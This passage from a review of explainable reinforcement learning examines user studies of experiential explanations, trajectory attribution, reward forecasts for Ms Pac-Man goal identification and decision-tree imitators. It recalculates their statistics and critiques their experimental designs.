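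Researchers could test whether an explanation is faithful to the agent by changing the game, as Atrey and colleagues did with saliency maps. The answer about barracks implies that the agent would build them if it had three supply depots. Researchers could load that position, add two depots and see what the agent does, but neither StarCraft paper reports this test. A study with people could similarly include an agent with a planted fault, such as building depots at fixed times. People who had learned only how the game works would probably mispredict its actions.

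## Explanations built from training experience and shown to people

Ao and colleagues argue that people can understand an agent by looking at how it learned, as they can with a student. Other researchers have tested versions of this idea with people without showing them weights. One group turned the agent's experience into sentences about goals and dangers, and another showed people the recorded runs an agent had learned from.

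### A predictor for each source of reward

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, start from the fact that a Q-value is a single number. A robot that loses points near a staircase learns lower Q-values for moves in that direction, but the numbers don't show that the stairs were the reason. To keep this information, the researchers train extra networks called influence predictors alongside the agent. Each predictor covers one source of reward, such as the goal or a type of dangerous object. It learns from the agent's own moves, but it receives only the rewards from its source, with any minus sign removed:

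U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

This is the corrected estimate from Q-learning, applied only to source c. The predictors have no effect on what the agent does, so the agent can keep its usual design. But somebody has to set up the predictors before training, as with REVEAL-IT's record of the weights.

For example, suppose the agent loses 1 point for hitting an obstacle and γ is 0.9. A move that hits the obstacle has an influence of 1. The influence is 0.81 if the agent needs three moves to reach the obstacle and 0.39 if it needs ten. Because the formula takes the maximum, the predictor for a danger measures how soon the agent could reach it if it tried, whereas a reward bar for the same danger shows the loss expected under the agent's actual policy. If the agent always avoids the obstacle, the bar could be close to zero while the influence is high.

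To get an explanation, the user suggests a different action. A simulator plays out two paths, one with the agent's choice and one with the user's, and the software averages each predictor's values along each path. In a made-up example, the average influence of the stairs is 0.2 if the robot goes down and 0.8 if it goes up. The goal's influence is about the same on both paths, so the software leaves it out and fills in a template for the stairs. In the paper's version of the explanation, the robot "fears" falling down the stairs if it goes up, and going down "feels safer". People supply the names and consequences, such as "stairs" and "fall down".

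Averaging can make a path look safer than it is. A path with one step right beside the stairs (0.9) and nine steps far from them (0.1 each) averages 0.18. It would count as safer than a short path that stays at 0.3 throughout, even though the first path goes much closer to the stairs.

The predictors are separate from the policy, so the researchers checked how well they match it. The action with the most positive and least negative influence was the agent's choice 72 per cent of the time, and a classifier trained on the same values reached 76 per cent. Agreement rose to 83 per cent in states where at least one influence was above 0.1, and to over 90 per cent at higher thresholds. But a robot that avoids a corridor for an unrelated reason would still get the sentence about the stairs if the corridor led past them.

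### Finding out which shape is dangerous

Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested the sentences on 81 people recruited online. The agent, a red triangle, had to reach a green square in a small grid with coloured shapes. Some shapes were dangerous, but participants didn't know which. In each of three rounds, they predicted whether the agent would go up or down, then saw the right answer. Three of the four groups also saw an explanation.

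The first round was rigged. The software decided which shape was dangerous only after the participant had answered, so that the answer was always wrong. The same shape then stayed dangerous in the other two rounds, which were the ones that counted. One group saw the sentences, and another saw a heat map of the agent's highest predicted reward at each position. A third saw the average Q-values of the two paths, such as 9.84 for going up and 9.66 for going down. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

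| Explanation | Participants | Second round right | Third round right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 21 | 19 | 20 | 18 (86%) |
| Average Q-values | 21 | 17 | 17 | 14 (67%) |
| Value heat map | 19 | 15 | 15 | 12 (63%) |
| None | 20 | 15 | 14 | 11 (55%) |

Guessing would get both right a quarter of the time, so even people without an explanation learned a good deal from the agent's moves. The group with sentences did significantly better than the group without explanations, but not significantly better than the other two. The paper reports a test statistic of 4.404 with three degrees of freedom, which would mean a p value of about .22. Comparing two groups takes one degree of freedom, which gives a p value of about .04, and an exact test on the counts gives the same result. Testing the counts for any difference among the four groups gives p = .19. The advantage is plausible,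 but it depends on seven people.

The groups also received different information. The whole task was to work out which shape to avoid, and the sentences named that shape, for example as "the dangerous blue obstacles". The heat map and Q-values didn't name any object. Participants still had to apply the information to a new map, so the sentences didn't completely give away the answer. But a plain note that blue squares are dangerous might have worked just as well, without any influence predictors. Reward bars labelled "goal" and "blue squares" would have been another fair comparison.

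Participants also rated the explanations from 1 to 5. The sentences had the highest average on every question except the one about trust. For understanding how the agent navigates, the sentences averaged 4.38, compared with 3.28 for the Q-values and 3.00 for the heat map. They also scored significantly higher than the heat map for satisfaction (3.71 against 2.63) and completeness (3.62 against 2.42). In written comments, 17 of the 21 people who saw the sentences called them useful, compared with 10 of 21 for the Q-values and 6 of 19 for the heat map. One person who saw the sentences still wanted to know what made the purple circles safer than the blue squares.

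The researchers also built influence predictors for Crafter, a two-dimensional game based on Minecraft. The agent had to collect wood, stone and iron, make tools and finally dig up a diamond. It had 15 predictors for outcomes such as making a pickaxe, fighting zombies and staying healthy. In nine test runs, adding the positive predictors and subtracting the negative ones gave values that differed from the agent's own estimates by about 3 per cent. These predictors learned from what the agent actually did next, so they are probably closer to reward decomposition than the ones in the grid. The explanations were also longer. One contrasted a sparse forest, where the agent could get wood and then build a table, with a dense forest full of zombies.

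The researchers prepared a disguised version of Crafter in which zombies look like ducks and trees look like rocks, presumably so that people couldn't rely on what they knew about Minecraft. The StarCraft experiments had no such precaution. The version of the paper published in 2025 reports a second study with people.

### Leaving out part of the training data

The sentences summarise the agent's experience without mentioning any event from training. In *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) show people the recorded runs themselves, which they call trajectories. Their agents learn offline, from a fixed collection of recordings made by other agents. This avoids the problem Rege describes, because leaving out a run can't change which data the agent collects later.

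Retraining the agent without each possible set of runs would take far too long, so the method first groups similar runs. A sequence network turns each observation, action and reward in a run into a list of numbers, and the average of these lists represents the run. A clustering algorithm then groups runs with similar averages and determines the number of clusters. In a small grid world, 60 runs formed 10 clusters. For the submarine game Seaquest, the researchers cut 717 runs into pieces of 30 steps, which formed 8 clusters. The researchers interpret clusters like these as representing behaviours such as falling into lava or filling up with oxygen.

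The next step is to train a new agent without each cluster, with the same settings and the same initial weights as the original. To explain a decision, the software asks all these agents what they would do in the same state. It keeps the clusters whose removal changes the action most. If several are left, it picks the one whose removal changes the training data least, measured by the distance between summaries of the data with and without the cluster. For the soldier's step north, the result might look like this (all details invented):

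| Cluster left out | Retrained soldier's move | Change in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding villagers at the bridge | Attack | 0.3 |
| Getting hurt on the northern path | North | 0.1 |
| Hunting skeletons | Attack | 0.6 |

Removing either the first or the third cluster changes the move. The software attributes the decision to the first because removing it changes the data less. If the soldier learned to guard villagers from each of two clusters, removing only one might change nothing, and the method could miss both.

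The explanation consists of three runs from the chosen cluster. In one grid-world example, it attributed the agent's move right to three runs, some of which never came near the agent's position. A saliency map could not have shown this link. For a simulated running robot, the runs showed that a set of joint forces corresponded to getting up from the floor, a movement anyone can recognise.

Retraining is a more direct test than the gradient-based attribution of training data, but the Seaquest results are hard to interpret. Whichever cluster the researchers left out, the retrained agent disagreed with the original in 90 to 94 per cent of cases. Seaquest has 18 possible actions, so two agents that chose at random would disagree about 94 per cent of the time. The retrained agents had apparently learned very different policies, and their disagreement may have little to do with the missing cluster.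 A useful control would be to leave out the same number of randomly chosen runs.

With so much disagreement, the rule about the smallest change in the data probably decided many cases. The two clusters whose removal changed the data least received 57 per cent of all attributions. Removing one raised the agent's predicted total reward from 86 to 87, and removing the other raised it to 89. Removing a third cluster cut the prediction to 3, yet that cluster received only 3 per cent of the attributions. Deshmukh and colleagues write that the original agent's prediction matches or exceeds those of all the retrained agents, but the agents retrained without either of the first two clusters had higher predictions.

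### Do people pick the same runs?

The human study involved ten people who fully understood the grid world. They saw a move by the agent, along with runs the method had identified, a random run and a run from a different cluster. In the first task, participants chose the run that best explained the move, and on average 70 per cent chose one of the method's runs. In the second, they marked every run they thought relevant. Nine of the ten marked one of the method's two runs, but they often considered the other no better than a random one.

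The first result may be less impressive than it sounds. The chart for the second task shows two runs from the method and two others. If the first task offered the same choice, guessing would give 50 per cent.

Deshmukh and colleagues conclude that people fail to identify the real causes of a decision 30 per cent of the time, and that this shows the need for such explanations. This assumes that the method is right whenever it disagrees with people, but the result could equally mean that the method is wrong 30 per cent of the time. The study also measured only whether participants agreed with the method, which they could do even if they learned nothing from the runs. It didn't ask them to predict a move or describe the agent after seeing the runs.

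Two teams later repeated the work. Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, concluded that they could not support the claim about people because the original experiments were too limited. Feng, Bot and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"*, had to write their own code for Seaquest and the running robot. They found that the method itself worked, but their larger human study suggested that people have more trouble interpreting the runs in more complex environments, which is where they most need help.

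Part of the trouble may be that a long run contains several behaviours, and viewers can't tell which one matters. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides runs into segments that each show one behaviour, and attributes actions to those segments. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) also notes that clusters can be hard to interpret, and instead ranks whole runs by an importance score based on the agent's value estimates.

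### TREX and agents with several objectives

*TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) extends the method to agents that must balance several objectives. For example, a running robot should be fast but save energy, and a user sets the weight of each objective. TREX was not tested on people.

TREX also explains the agent by how it behaves after training, and no longer by the experience it learned from. It records 25 new runs by the finished agent for each choice of weights, cuts them into 20-step pieces and clusters the pieces. A smaller network learns to imitate the agent from all the pieces, and further copies of this network each learn with one cluster left out.

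For each objective, TREX calculates how much of the return, the total reward over a run, disappears with the cluster:

ΔR = (R_all − R_without) / R_all

A cluster gets a high score if leaving it out shifts the balance between the objectives, for example by raising one and lowering the other. With equal weights on speed and energy saving, the robot's returns were:

| Cluster left out | Speed | Energy saving |
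|---|---|---|
| None | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Cluster 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| Cluster 1 | 2,206 | 2,004 |
| Cluster 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 |

Without cluster 0, speed rose by 34 per cent and energy saving fell by 15 per cent. (The paper's discussion reverses these two effects.) The researchers then watched typical clips from each cluster and found short, slow hops in cluster 0 and longer, faster strides in the other two. This fits the results for clusters 0 and 2. But speed also rose by 24 per cent without cluster 1, which is odd if that cluster taught the imitator to run fast.

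The imitating network can also differ from the agent by as much as the effects it is meant to measure. For a swimming robot that prioritised saving energy, the imitator's return for speed was 36 per cent higher than the agent's, while leaving out any single cluster changed that return by 5 to 28 per cent. Rajapakse and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the two networks are a limitation, and that training another network for every cluster takes a lot of computation.

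### Watching a robot at three stages of training

The study by Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), *Can You See How I Learn?*, comes closest to showing people an agent's training directly. They wanted to know what people infer when watching a robot learn, because people who teach robots often give feedback based on a misunderstanding. They saved the policies of two simulated robots at regular intervals during training and recorded how each saved policy behaved. One robot cleaned a room without breaking vases, and the other pushed a box of medication across a table.

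Thirty-four people watched an early, a middle and a late clip of each robot. After every clip, they estimated how far the robot had learned the task, as a percentage. They also described its goals, its knowledge, how it made decisions and how it learned. The questionnaire didn't test whether people could predict the robot's next move. No comparison group saw only the finished robot, so the study can't show whether seeing the earlier stages helps.

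An earlier round of interviews with nine people shows how such clips can mislead. Watching an agent cross a frozen lake, one participant thought it wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward didn't include safety. People also talked about the agent as if it were realising a mistake or thinking over its next step. Hilpert and colleagues suspect that their material encouraged this, since the agent looked like a person and one question was about what was going on in its brain. People who saw the training in six short clips made about three times as many remarks as people who saw it in two long videos, though their remarks weren't necessarily more accurate.

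No published experiment seems to have shown people training curves or drawings of a changing network and then tested what they knew about the agent's behaviour. Greydanus and colleagues made saliency maps at successive stages of training, but the 31 students in their study saw only maps of trained agents.

### From runs and sentences to drawings of weights

We can infer little about REVEAL-IT's drawings from the results for the sentences, because the drawings don't refer to anything people can see in the task. The sentences may also have helped for reasons unrelated to training, since someone who knew the reward function could have written them without watching the agent learn.

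The value heat map is a closer comparison because, like the drawings, it shows numbers from inside the agent without naming any objects. It should be easier to read than the drawings, since it is laid out like the grid. Yet 12 of 19 people with the heat map got both predictions right, compared with 11 of 20 without any explanation, and 7 of the 19 said it was not useful. With groups this small, the true effect could be anything from about 23 percentage points worse to 39 points better. The result is a reason to doubt that a less familiar picture of the network would help people much, but it can't rule out that it would.

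Software could make weight drawings easier to read by attaching to each highlighted connection a few clips of the recorded runs that changed it most. A viewer who clicked on a thick line in the household agent's network might then see the agent reaching for the microwave. An experiment to test whether the drawing itself helps would need four groups, as in the tank game, with the drawing, the clips, both or neither. If people with both predicted the agent's behavior no better than people with only the clips, the designers could leave out the drawing. The software would also have to choose the right clips, and the experiments on attribution so far provide little evidence that it would.

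## Identifying an agent's goal from its explanation: the 2025 comparison

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, the same 100 people saw four kinds of explanation and, for each, tried to identify which of four goals the agent had learned to pursue. Mark Towers of the University of Southampton and his three co-authors chose this task because earlier studies had mostly asked people to predict an agent's next move. Two of the four kinds of explanation were Towers's own, and they ranked first and second. His doctoral thesis, *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents’ Decision-Making* (2025), describes the experiment in more detail.

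### Four goals in Ms Pac-Man

The researchers trained four agents to play Ms Pac-Man, each with its own reward. Energy pills are what the earlier Pac-Man experiments called power pills. A time step is one move by the agent.

| Goal | Reward | How often it comes |
|---|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot | Every two or three steps |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each pill or blue ghost | Every 20 to 30 steps |
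| Survive | +0.5 for each step alive | Every step |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for each step alive | Every step |

The last goal is deliberately odd, since people who debug agents also have to recognise behaviour that no sensible player would show.

Software picked 20 positions from the agents' games, favouring ones that differed from one another and where the choice of move mattered. The researchers produced all four kinds of explanation for every agent in every position, which gave 320 questions.

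One explanation was a video. The software searches recordings of the agent's earlier play for the moment most like the current position and shows what the agent did next. To compare screens, a neural network E turns each one into a short list of numbers, and the software picks the recorded screen oᵢ with the smallest distance to the current screen ô:

‖E(oᵢ) − E(ô)‖

The second explanation was a saliency map made with SARFA, the method that had helped chess players solve puzzles. The third was a sentence naming the agent's next move, which is close to no explanation. Gyevnar and Towers suggest such a description as a possible baseline. The fourth was a forecast of the agent's future rewards.

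### Splitting the Q-value by time

Reward bars split a Q-value by type of reward, but they don't show when the agent expects each reward. Temporal reward decomposition splits it by time step instead:

Q(s, a) = E[R₀] + E[γR₁] + E[γ²R₂] + … + E[everything from step N on]

The agent's network outputs these N + 1 numbers for each action. Their sum is the ordinary Q-value, which the agent uses to choose its action as before.

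Towers gives the example of a drone that can fly down to collect four coins worth 1 point each, or up to reach a chest worth 4 points. With γ = 0.95, its predictions are:

| Move | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

The two Q-values are close, and neither shows that one route gives its reward a little at a time while the other gives it all at the end. Without discounting, both routes are worth 4 points, so the drone chooses the coins only because they come sooner.

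The usual training error compares only the total with its target, and many different lists have the same total. A network that Towers trained this way did not learn the right list, so he gave each number its own target. The target for the first number is the reward the agent has just received. Each later target is γ times the previous number in the list for the next state, and the last one also includes any rewards beyond the end of the list. For example, after the drone's first move down, the list for its new state begins 1, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86. Multiplying these by 0.95 and putting the 0 points for the first move in front gives the first row of the table.

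Towers retrained existing agents for three Atari games in this way, and their scores were close to the originals'. The forecasts also made sense. A Breakout agent forecast a reward about every 15 steps, which fits a game where the ball has to travel back to the bricks. The forecasts spread more distant rewards over several steps because their timing was less certain.

In the goal study, the forecast covered the next 40 steps. Participants saw a chart of the forecast and a one-sentence summary written by GPT-4o, a language model. The summary was there because Towers expected people without technical training to struggle with the chart alone.

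### What people could tell from each explanation

The participants were English speakers from North America and the UK, recruited online. All but three had played Ms Pac-Man at least once or twice. They answered four questions for each kind of explanation and didn't find out whether they were right. Someone guessing at random would be right 25 per cent of the time. Each of the last four columns in the table shows the number of correct answers out of about 100.

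| Explanation | Correct overall | Eat dots | Pills and ghosts | Survive | Lose a life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 41 | 69 | 58 | 45 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 31 | 31 | 27 | 51 |
| Next move | 28.7% | 25 | 18 | 46 | 26 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 27 | 21 | 27 | 16 |

The researchers report no statistical test against chance. If the 400 answers for each explanation were independent, guessing would usually get 21 to 29 per cent of them right. The scores for the video and the forecast are above this range, and the other two are within it. The abstract states that only one explanation beat chance, which is true only if an explanation has to work for every goal.

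The forecast's lead over guessing came almost entirely from the agent that tried to lose a life. Its rewards were the only negative ones, so people could recognise it from the sign alone. For the other three agents, about 30 per cent of answers were right, which is at the edge of what guessing could produce. The chart probably contained the information people needed, since surviving gives a small reward at every step while pills and ghosts give rewards only occasionally, but they couldn't use it. They mistook the surviving agent for the dot eater 42 times and identified it correctly 27 times.

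The 46 correct answers for the surviving agent in the "next move" row are weaker evidence that people identified its goal than they appear, because people who saw only the next move also chose "survive" in about a third of the questions about the other agents. Towers suggests that they may have preferred to believe that an agent was trying to survive. The next move was also often uninformative, because agents with different goals had the same best move in nine of the 20 positions.

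With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four agents. Towers concludes that people consistently mistook one goal for another because they and the network disagreed about which parts of the screen mattered. Guessing is a simpler explanation. A chi-squared test on the published answers finds no significant evidence that people's choices depended on the agent (p ≈ .20). Five of the 100 people got three or four of their saliency questions right, as expected from guessing. This doesn't contradict the chess result, which concerned single moves rather than long-term goals.

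The video did best of the four explanations, but it's also the closest to watching the agent play. A clip of Ms Pac-Man chasing a blue ghost makes the goal fairly obvious. The study had no group that saw a clip from a random moment in the same agent's play, so we can't tell whether searching for a similar position helped. People who saw the video still got 47 per cent of the answers wrong. They mistook the dot eater 46 times for the agent whose goal was pills and ghosts, slightly more often than they identified it correctly, perhaps because Ms Pac-Man eats dots on the way to everything else.

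Experience with AI made no clear difference. Participants who had some were correct 33 per cent of the time, and the rest 36 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that they asked only four questions per explanation, included no attention checks, and used agents that sometimes played badly. Some participants found the images too small, and some complained that the named move would have taken Ms Pac-Man into a wall.

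### Confidence and self-rated understanding

Participants rated their confidence after every answer. After each set of four questions, they also rated how well the explanation had helped them understand the agent's goal, from 1 to 5. The table combines the "confident" and "very confident" ratings.

| Explanation | Correct overall | Average rating of understanding | Confident answers | Correct among confident answers |
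|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 3.56 | 271 | 57% |
| Next move | 28.7% | 3.50 | 220 | 28% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 | 188 | 24% |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 3.01 | 180 | 37% |

People were confident in 859 of their 1,600 answers, and 38 per cent of the confident answers were right. Confidence was most informative for the video, where 57 per cent of confident answers and 46 per cent of the others were right. For the next move, people were right least often when they were very confident (21 per cent). A person's average confidence correlated only weakly with their accuracy (0.159).

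The video had both the highest rating for understanding and the highest accuracy, but the other ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. People felt they understood the agent almost as well from its next move as from the video, although their answers based on the next move were little better than guesses. The forecast had the lowest rating but the second-highest accuracy.

In an earlier survey, Towers asked 26 students to rate explanations of three other Atari games. The same kind of video averaged 3.5 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for two kinds of saliency map. This ranking matches the goal study, which found the video more useful than a saliency map. But the survey didn't test what the students had learned, and Towers acknowledges that it could show only what people preferred.

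### The argument over ratings

Earlier in 2025, Gyevnar and Towers had made the general case against relying on ratings. They argue that researchers should judge an explanation by its "actionability", its ability to change what people do. Ratings can vary with how a question is worded and who answers it. Many researchers also borrow standard questionnaires without knowing much about survey design, then call an explanation successful without testing it for its intended purpose.

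For debugging, Gyevnar and Towers propose using the prediction tests described at the beginning and asking people to identify an agent's sub-goal. In the soldier game, a person might have to work out that the soldier is heading for the nearest bridge. But researchers have not agreed on a definition of a sub-goal and may have to label the positions by hand. They can also time people's answers, which is easy but produces noisy data.

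For teamwork, they suggest measuring how well a person and an agent work together. Suppose a person plays the villager, and the soldier announces that it's about to cross the bridge because a skeleton is coming from the south. The villager can move closer, which gives the soldier time to attack the nearest skeletons. Researchers could compare the team's score and speed with and without such messages, and count how often the two get in each other's way, such as when the villager stays beside the soldier for safety instead of farming. These measures matter in practice, but conflicts are hard to count, and a team may do well without any explanation.

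Gyevnar and Towers would still collect ratings, partly to learn which explanations people prefer and may adopt. They would also compare the ratings with participants' performance, because someone who is confident in a wrong idea of an agent may be worse off than someone who saw no explanation.

The strongest reason to take satisfaction and trust seriously is that they can affect whether people use an explanation. Participants in a paid study have to look at it, but an engineer at work can close it. The reward forecast helped people recognise the agent whose goal was to lose a life, but they also found it the hardest explanation to use. If engineers give up on it after a minute, its accuracy in a study has little practical value. But people may readily adopt an explanation they learn nothing from, judging by the ratings for the next move, and they may dislike one that works, as they did with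 the altered Pac-Man frames.

A study could measure use directly by letting participants choose whether to open an explanation and then scoring their decisions about the agent. An explanation would score well only if people opened it and learned from it.

The results of objective tests also depend on what researchers ask. Asking about long-term goals favours explanations that show the future, the kind Towers developed. Saliency maps might do better if participants were asked which objects an agent responds to.

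### Following a decision tree in ReShap

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) combines a comprehension test with a trust rating. Its software trains simple models to imitate an agent. The user study used a decision tree that imitates a Ms Pac-Man agent and scores about as well as the original. A network first condenses the screen into 16 numbers, called features, and each branch of the tree compares one feature with a threshold rather than referring to ghosts or dots. In the paper's example, the tree chooses action 7 when feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is below 1.97 and feature 11 is below 20.08.

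Fifty participants saw the tree and four game states, and had to work out which action the tree would output. The researchers recorded their accuracy and response times. The task requires only comparing numbers, so someone who had never heard of Ms Pac-Man could do it. It tests whether people can follow the tree, but not whether they know what the agent is trying to do. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the features have no clear meaning. The published questions also don't seem to fit the published tree, because they give values for features 2, 4 and 12, many in the thousands, but the tree's first branch depends on feature 13.

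For the trust task, the researchers planned to show people clips of the original agent and its imitator and ask them to rate both. In the experiment they describe, participants instead gave the tree a single rating after the four questions, from "very low trust" to "very high trust". The researchers call this task "trust calibration", but calibration means trusting a system as much as it deserves, so participants would have to rate both a reliable tree and an unreliable one to test it. The researchers already had suitable examples from a moon-landing game, where one tree kept 82 per cent of its agent's reward and another only 46 per cent.

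The paper presents the participants' results only as charts, and the human study had no comparison group. The study therefore provides little support for the paper's conclusion that the method preserves "human comprehensibility and trust".

### The same tasks with highlighted weight updates

Researchers could use the same goal-identification task to test highlighted weight updates. They would train four agents from the same initial weights with different rewards, show participants a drawing of one agent's updates and offer the same four answers. Each agent's drawing would be the same in all 20 positions, so there would be only four drawings to ask about instead of 80 explanations. Confidence ratings and timing would not need to change.

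The task of predicting the next move could also be used unchanged, because the drawing doesn't identify the move. But the drawing would give people no new information from one position to the next unless it also marked the active parts of the network, as REVEAL-IT's drawings do. People could also be asked which change to the scene would alter the agent's choice, though nothing in the drawing corresponds to a ghost or a villager.

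Asking participants to identify sub-goals would suit REVEAL-IT better than most systems because its household chores already consist of named subtasks, such as opening the microwave. A participant could look at a drawing and pick the subtask it belongs to. The researchers would first have to remove the labels, which show the answer in the published figure.

ReShap's comprehension task would not work without changes. A person can follow a decision tree to an action, but to calculate one from highlighted updates they would also need the agent's input and its current weights, including the ones that didn't change. The planned comparison of clips would not work either, because a drawing of updates can't play the game as a second agent. Researchers could instead ask people how much they trust the household agent before and after seeing the drawing.

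The teamwork example would also need a different design. The soldier's message helps because the villager learns from it what is about to happen, while weight updates record what changed in training. People could study the drawings and then share a kitchen with the household agent. To find out whether the drawings helped, researchers would need to compare these people's scores with those of a group that did the same chores without seeing the drawings.
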